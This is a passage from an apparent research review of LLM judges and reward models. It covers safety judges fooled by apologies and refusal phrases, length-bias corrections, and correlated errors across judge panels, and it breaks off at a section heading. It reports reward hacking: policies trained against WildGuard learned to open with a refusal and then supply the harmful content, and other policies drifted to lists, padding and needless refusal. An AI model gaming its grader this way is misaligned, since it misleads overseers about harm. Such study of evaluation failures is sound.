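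Larger judges had no consistent advantage. In four of the five families, the smaller judge reacted more to an apology when comparing two models, but in the GPT-4 family it reacted slightly less. Larger judges mostly agreed with the human labels more often, but no judge agreed more than 71% of the time, and judges that agreed more often were not necessarily less sensitive to wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that smaller models may have picked up the bias by training on larger models' output, but they did not test this.

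Wording such as an apology can change a comparison between two answers more easily than a verdict on one. Suppose a judge gives each answer a safety score, calls scores above 0 safe, and adds 0.5 for an apology. An apology raises a harmful answer from −2 to −1.5, so the judge still calls it unsafe. But the apology makes that answer win a comparison with another that scores −2. The bonus can change a single verdict only when the answer is within 0.5 of the threshold, but it can change a comparison whenever the two answers are within 0.5 of each other, however harmful both are.

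GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 97 points to 15 fits this explanation, because answers from two models usually differ in more than an apology. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not ask for verdicts on single answers, so they did not compare the two kinds of judgment directly. A win means only that the judge rated one answer safer than the other, and both may be harmful. The damage comes when developers rank models by these wins or use them as preference data, because that would reward the apology itself.

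### How refusals came to look safe

Refusing a harmful request is usually the right response, so a refusal is good evidence that an answer is safe. Relying on that evidence becomes a shortcut when a judge rates an answer as safe because it contains a refusal phrase, regardless of what else the answer contains.

Generators write refusals in a very uniform style. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted the first five words of each reply. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies to ordinary requests and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful requests began with the same words. In a separate experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, both within roughly 100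 training steps.

According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), including refusal statements in safety-training answers also makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, especially when the statements come early in the answer.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the training data for the judge WildGuard and found that all 10,651 refusals among its 21,286 answers to harmful requests are labelled harmless. In the training data for GuardReasoner, another family of judges, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Developers often build such datasets by taking harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without it. A judge trained on these datasets can do well by looking for refusals.

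Feng and colleagues tested for the shortcut by adding refusal phrases to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. At least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the answers, compared with less than 1% for three unrelated sentences. The refusal phrases changed the verdicts of two GuardReasoner models on 22% and 16% of the answers. For two judges trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe answers, the rate was only about 5%, roughly the same as for unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic answers that decline in other ways, such as explaining the harm or offering different help.

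Three parts of the shared shortcut have therefore been measured: generators answer harmful requests with stock refusals, some judges' training data label nearly all refusals harmless, and those judges give too much credit to refusal phrases. The causal link between the data and the bias is an inference, because the judges also differ in other ways and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one judge on both kinds of data. Two other judge families, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also have the bias to varying degrees, but their training data are undisclosed.

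The evidence that disclaimers help harmful answers pass as safe is weaker. Safety training can teach a generator to add them, and a checklist judge can reward boilerplate ones when its criteria include them. But the largest measured effects on safety verdicts come from apologies and refusals, so cautious phrases may not all work equally well.

### Training against a safety judge

If judges overrate refusal phrases, a generator trained on their scores could learn to include the phrases while still giving harmful answers. Researchers have trained generators against safety judges and then measured harm in other ways, and in most of these experiments harm fell.

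The most obvious failure was too much refusal. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on a judge's safety score became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. Training with a reward that also penalised excessive refusal raised the model's safety score from about 60 to over 97, as measured by WildGuard, a judge not used in training.

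Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained each model on difficult requests that it wrote itself, with WildGuard as the judge. They then tested the models with other judges, and the improvement was not limited to WildGuard's scores. On one set of adversarial requests, the share of answers that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful fell from 30.5% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 21.8% to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

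A second automated judge is only a partly independent check, because safety judges miss many of the same harmful answers. Lee and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial typed decision model. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 if the two models' errors were independent. WildGuard confidently missed 16 of the 30.

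They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO, using a safety judge's verdict as the reward on harmful requests and penalizing refusals of other requests. Two checking judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also scored the answers but did not affect the training. The researchers measured passed harm, the share of answers to harmful requests that a checking judge labels harmful but the training judge confidently passes. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150–299 for Llama, with two runs for each reward.

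| Reward on harmful requests | Harmful answers, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
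| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Training with Jev's probability as the reward made harmful answers rarer, including those that Jev passed as safe. In the first run, the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% early on to 18% later, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it could not. But harmful answers became so much rarer that those Jev passed still fell by almost two thirds. According to Qwen3Guard, harmful answers that Jev passed fell in all 11 runs that used this kind of reward, though the fall was statistically significant in only seven. The share of the remaining harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose in nine of the 11.

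A yes-or-no reward from the same judge produced a worse result. In 92% of GRPO groups on harmful requests, all eight answers received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. In both runs, the judge passed more harmful answers as safe. Yet the model's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have approved the training.

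People also checked 200 answers from two other Llama runs that used Jev's probability. They labelled ten answers harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. But the two annotators often disagreed, and they never both labelled any of these ten answers harmful. Of the confidently passed answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% had a final human label of harmful, so the checking judges probably overstate how many harmful answers Jev passes.

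The WildGuard runs are the closest evidence of a generator learning the refusal shortcut. Harmful answers almost disappeared by Qwen3Guard's count, but by gpt-oss's count, harmful answers that passed as safe became more common in both runs and roughly doubled in the first, where the change was statistically significant. Most of the answers behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. Refusal phrases also swayed WildGuard more than any other judge in the tests by Feng and colleagues, so training on its scores gave the policy an incentive to write them.

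The HarmBench classifier again measured a large improvement, with harmful answers falling from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%, so the gains that Liu and colleagues found with it don't rule out the same behaviour in their models. On StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, the average harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. But the significant increase in harmful answers that passed as safe comes from one run and one checking judge, and nobody labelled the WildGuard answers by hand.

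## Taking a style preference out of the grader

If a reward model overrates long answers, developers can estimate how much it pays for length and take that amount off every score:

corrected reward = reward − g × feature

The feature is anything measurable in an answer, such as its length in hundreds of words. The coefficient g is the average rise in reward for each extra unit of the feature. Developers estimate g by regression on a fixed collection of answers that the reward model has scored. After the subtraction, the reward no longer rises with length in that collection. Lamparth and colleagues treat this formula as the general form of several published corrections, which differ mainly in how they measure the feature and fit the relationship.

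### When length carries some quality

The regression uses only scores and measured features, so g also includes any unmeasured quality that tends to come with length. Suppose a reward model scores quality correctly but adds 0.5 for every 100 words, and each extra 100 words in the collection comes with 0.3 more quality because longer answers cover more. The regression then gives g = 0.8.

| Invented answer | Words | Quality | Reward | Reward − 0.8 per 100 words | Reward − 0.5 per 100 words |
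|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Long and more complete | 300 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Long and padded | 300 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The original reward ranks the padded answer above the short one, although they are equally good. Subtracting 0.8 removes this error but ranks the short answer above the more complete one. Subtracting 0.5 makes each answer's reward match its true quality, but finding that figure requires a separate measure of quality.

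Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting different fractions of g and checking the quality of the policy that each one produces. If some fraction improves the policy, the full correction was too large. If none does, the feature contained information about quality that the reward needs.

In a case from Bu and colleagues (2025), two ways of taking length out of the reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues proposed a weight for length that depends on the prompt. In a single training run, GPT-4o chose the resulting policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and an ordinary policy's in 28%, although the new policy's answers were shorter.

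### Where the pressure goes

Removing one preference can strengthen the effect of another. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a hedge, and the hedge adds 20 tokens. The reward model adds 0.02 per token and subtracts 0.4 for hedging, so the two effects cancel and training doesn't change the share of hedged answers. If a developer removes the length bonus, every hedged answer scores 0.4 below the same answer without the hedge. By the training formula from earlier, with β at 0.5, the share of hedged answers would fall from 50% to 31%. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution.

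To look for it in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by GRPO against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and did four training runs at each setting. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model answers in its own words while stating how likely it is to be right.

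| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved it. But at λ = 8 the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence rose slightly while predicting less well which answers were right. Training without the penalty barely changed these figures, so the penalty caused these changes.

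It is less clear how the penalty had this effect. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8, and 15 of those points came from falling accuracy. It is not obvious why rewarding a confident tone would make a model less accurate on trivia. Lamparth and colleagues say their reading would be confirmed by testing whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence than before, but they did not run that test. Measured sycophancy, which the penalty could also have increased, showed no clear change.

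With a penalty of λ = 4, answers stayed close to the starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. A penalty of λ = 8 pushed answers well below the starting length and caused clear harm, but the four runs varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. These results come from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

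Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tried the same kind of length penalty on three other models with a different reward model. The policies' win rate still fell late in training. The remaining fault was needless refusal, which a length penalty does not address. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

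### What a fixed test set cannot show

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test a reward model on answers that other models wrote. The regression removes the effect of length on a set of answers like these by construction, so the correction will look successful when checked on similar answers. Training then produces new answers, where length may relate differently to the other features.

In the hedging example, suppose two generators train on the same corrected reward, one that hedges in 50% of its answers and one that hedges in 2%. The reward's score on any fixed test is the same whichever generator trains on it. But training reduces hedging to 31% in the first generator and to about 1% in the second, where hardly anyone would notice the change.

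Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They hold the reward, the correction and the test answers fixed and construct four starting models that end up with four different outcomes. No score calculated from the test answers can tell these outcomes apart, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. Adding more test pairs or more style categories doesn't help, because the missing information is about the generator. They sort outcomes by two measurements on the trained policy:

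| Quality of the policy's answers | Other style features unchanged | Another style feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful removal | Improvement with a new bias |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also prove that comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward is enough to find the right cell. This half of the result is close to true by definition, because the same measurements define the cells. To be useful in practice, it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lack for open-ended questions, and a complete list of features to watch. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy will miss a shift towards, for example, flattering openings or invented quotations.

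A developer can still reasonably use a fixed test to discard poor reward models, but not to certify that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and then optimised a policy against each. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, predicted how well its policy did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for training.

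### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of an answer rather than its score. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They average the hidden states of long correct answers, do the same for short correct answers to the same questions, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then remove the part of each new hidden state that lies along this direction before the final layer turns it into a score. If the hidden state were just (3, 4) and the direction for length were (1, 0), the final layer would receive (0, 4).

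The test used GSM8K word problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution averaging 171 words and a wrong one averaging 184, then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before → after | Long correct solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
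| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The four newer reward models penalized long solutions. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias. Removing the direction restored much of the lost accuracy without making the models worse at judging short solutions.

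Removing the older DeBERTa model's preference for length reduced it to guessing, but it had little ability to lose. With short solutions it had been right about half the time, which is chance. It had reached 83.7% only because the correct solution happened to be the long one in those pairs.

The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, a hedge on the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, its effect ranged from a 4-point gain to a 2-point loss. Results for stated confidence were mixed. Removing the directions for the confidence labels raised the correlation between a model's preferred label and whether it had found the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred labels had partly reflected real knowledge, which the correction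 discarded. Removing only half of the component left that model's correlation intact.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got right, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information, so a single subtraction can't separate them.

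Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The statistical test allowed for a loss of up to five points, so it rules out a larger drop. A smaller drop could still matter, because five points is about the spread among the top five reward models. RewardBench 2 is also a fixed test, and Fein and colleagues did not train a generator against the corrected reward models.

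### Two corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested corrected reward models in a setting closer to real use, having them choose among 64 answers to each prompt, all written by a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared removing the direction for length with a method from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had also developed the direction-removal method, so they were comparing their own method with a competing one.

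It worked by the measure that the curve targets. Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the result was different within prompts.

| Reward model | Correlation with length within a prompt: original | After curve subtraction | After direction removal | Win rate, curve subtraction | Win rate, direction removal |
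|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates compare the selected answers with those that the uncorrected reward model selected, using AlpacaEval's correction for length.

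A correction can remove the correlation between length and score overall but create one within each prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for a date and another for an essay. The essays are longer and score higher, but among the essays the reward model's scores don't depend on length. A curve fitted to both prompts together rises with length because the essays score higher, so subtracting it from the scores penalises the longer essays.

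The differences in win rate were small, and the curve subtraction might have done better if the researchers had adjusted its strength for each reward model. Huang and colleagues' own results were much more favourable, with the length-controlled win rate rising by about 7 to 9.5 points when they trained policies on the corrected reward. Removing the direction also made selections worse in one of five cases, AllenAI-Llama-8B, and no statistic from the fixed collection predicted which reward models would benefit.

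### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published corrections for evidence that a bias had gone rather than moved.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other style features were mostly unmeasured | 12 |
| No isolated measure of the correction's effect on a policy's quality | 13 |

Singhal and colleagues, who had traced most of the reward gain on WebGPT to length, are among the five. They balanced their preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often, which lowered the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. A length penalty used by Park and colleagues (2024) lowered their policy's win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45% at one setting. The corrections by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues are on the list because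 of the best-of-64 results, not because of anything in the original papers.

None of the 30 works measured whether the trained policy had become more confident, even though many targeted length, and shorter answers leave less room for hedging. This is a gap in the evidence, and some of the 12 works with better policies may well have removed the bias cleanly. Most of the 30 also appeared before anyone had set out the test they fail.

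### Scaling the reward by length

A length penalty that subtracts has another weakness. A generator can always collect the saving by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward instead:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average length is taken over the group of answers to the same prompt that GRPO compares, so the penalty allows longer answers to prompts that need them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and α is 0.33. For an answer of average length, a reward of 0.8 falls to 0.60. Halving the answer's length would raise that to 0.69, a gain of 0.09. For a poor answer with a reward of 0.1, halving the length gains only 0.01. The incentive to be brief is strongest for answers that are already good. The method requires non-negative rewards, since dividing a negative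 reward by a larger number would favour longer answers.

To choose α, Li and colleagues ran a short trial and took the largest value at which, in nearly every group, a top-scoring answer of average length still did at least as well as the group's average. They then trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The scores come from Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge.

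| Policy | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 1,139 | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Ordinary training doubled answer length. Rescaling kept the larger model's answers at their starting length, with a slightly higher score. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while training with rescaling raised it to 44.1.

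The same reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, marked down long solutions in the word-problem test. A developer relying on that test would have expected training to shorten answers, but on chat prompts training doubled their length.

In mathematics, Li and colleagues used an answer key both to check answers and to supply the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 52.4% of the problems from a 2024 competition before training, 57.1% after ordinary GRPO and 60.1% with rescaling, while its average solution shrank from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. This is good evidence that a model can write shorter solutions without becoming less accurate. But a reward from an answer key doesn't favour confident wording, so training had fewer other stylistic shortcuts to reinforce in place of length.

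The chat results are the closer comparison with Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, because both used the same reward model. The main chat results cover judged quality and length, but not factual accuracy, stated confidence or agreement with the user. A language-model judge could have given higher scores partly for markdown or an assured tone, so a 16-point gain does not rule out substitution. There is still reason to expect less harm than Lamparth and colleagues found, because the rescaling kept answers near their starting length instead of pushing them well below it, and it offered little reward for shortening poor answers. Running the TriviaQA test on these policies would show whether that was enough.

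### Changing how a judge works

Developers who use a commercial judge usually cannot edit its hidden states, but they can change its instructions or combine several verdicts. *Judging the Judges* covers nine such strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Its main results compare the baseline with four others: a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, judging the pair in both orders, and a combination of all three. If the two orders give different winners, the verdict is a tie.

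The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and how often it picked the known better answer on about 200 pairs from LLMBar. LLMBar directly tests for style shortcuts because the worse answer in each pair is superficially attractive.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Step by step | Both orders | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Step by step | Both orders | Combined |
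|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

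On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's by 7.3. These three gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rubric alone changed agreement by about two points at most. No strategy made a detectable difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On LLMBar, the combined strategy cut Llama's accuracy by 13 points. Every LLMBar pair has a clear winner, so a tie is always wrong, and a judge that picks correctly in only one of the two orders loses the point. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 13 points, the only significant gain on LLMBar, and did not lower any judge's accuracy on either benchmark.

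Improving a judge's agreement did not always make it less sensitive to style. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown over identical plain prose from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined strategy improved Claude's agreement most but raised its preference for markdown slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. No strategy consistently reduced the preference for padded answers across all judges. The paper recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but none of the strategies in its main results converts the answers to a common format.

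## More graders, different graders and independent answers

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several graders, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that a majority vote grows more accurate as voters are added, and approaches certainty, if every voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently. Language-model judges meet the first condition on many tasks, but they do not vote independently.

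### The effective number of judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far nine judges from seven model families were from being independent. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The correlation of two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 32% of items and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10%. With φ = 0.391, the average over Kohli's 36 pairs of judges, both will be wrong on about 19%. A formula from survey sampling turns φ into an effective number of judges:

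effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges on the panel. For Kohli's panel this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18, so nine judges are worth about two independent ones. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

| Judges on the panel | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
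| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 | 9.17 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

At Kohli's level of correlation, going from five judges to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent vote. Keeping five judges and halving the correlation between them adds more.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

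Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation. The effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on pairs from RewardBench, which have a definite better answer.

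The panel was hardly ever better than its best member:

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing panels with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. On the first set of sentence pairs the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Smarter ways of counting the votes added little. Of the methods that gave stable results, the best closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction, and some of these methods used the correct labels to set the weights.

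Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making mistakes on the same hard items.

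### Shared errors and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging helps with some errors and not others. Suppose that each judge's score is the true quality of the answer plus two errors, one that all the judges share and one private to that judge. Private errors point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. The shared error is the same in every score, so it remains:

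variance of the average error = shared variance + private variance / number of judges

If each judge's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.391 is shared, the average error of nine judges has a variance of 0.391 + 0.609/9 = 0.459. That equals 1/2.18, which matches the effective number of 2.18 judges given by the formula.

Disagreement within a panel measures only the errors the judges don't share, so sending contested answers to a person can miss the errors they all make. Suppose three judges score a polished answer at 7.2, 7.0 and 6.8. The answer may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4, with every judge adding 3 points for the polish. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that for any shared error, some other assignment of true quality would produce exactly the same scores. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore detect shared error,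 which takes evidence from outside the panel to find.

A stronger judge is an imperfect source of that evidence. If researchers subtract its score from every panel member's score, its own mistakes enter every difference and look like an error the panel shares. In theory, two outside references with unrelated errors would solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab compared two references from different model families. The two references' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where neither was much use for checking the other.

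The shared error matters more when a generator searches for high scores. Under best-of-N selection, and provided that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average amount by which the panel overrates the chosen answer is at most

√(2 × variance of the average error × ln N)

leaving aside any fixed amount that the panel adds to every answer to a prompt. With N = 16, and one judge's typical error as the unit, the ceiling is 2.35 for a single judge, 0.78 for nine independent judges and 1.59 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.391. The correlated panel lowers the ceiling by about a third, where independent judges would lower it by two thirds.

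### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found this pattern in reward models. They pretrained Google's small T5 model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences, but they often disagreed once a policy had trained against one of them. When scoring the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining gave their top score to different answers more than half the time.

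They then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, which may have inflated all three figures, but a separately prompted language model also favoured the ensembles.

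The ensemble did not help with style shortcuts that every member rewarded. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality. When the reward was for factual consistency with the source, they became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about answers close to their training data, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction when training moves the policy far from that data.

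Afrin and Shihab also found a modest benefit in their own test of five newer judges. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. The five-judge average chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its choices less, but it still chose a wrong answer for most of the problems with a correct answer available. None of the five alternative ways of using the judges chose correct answers significantly more often than a plain average.

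### A different kind of judge

Language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, which a judge with a different design might not share. One such design is the typed decision model, which returns probabilities without writing an explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of these models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, lower-priced language-model judges on the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

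On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the three language models repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%, given how often each judge chose that answer elsewhere. For the Decider, the rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

The labels may explain part of the overlap. On the benchmarks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed, and the judges may have agreed on a defensible answer to those items. The judges may also have been trained on related material. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of its training data. Jev's training data is secret.

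The overlap limits what a developer gains from combining the two kinds of judge. In a cascade, the cheap judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. With the fast judges as the second stage, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Taking the median verdict of several judges did no better than using the most accurate one. Cascades are mainly useful for saving money, since the language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

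### Training a policy against a panel

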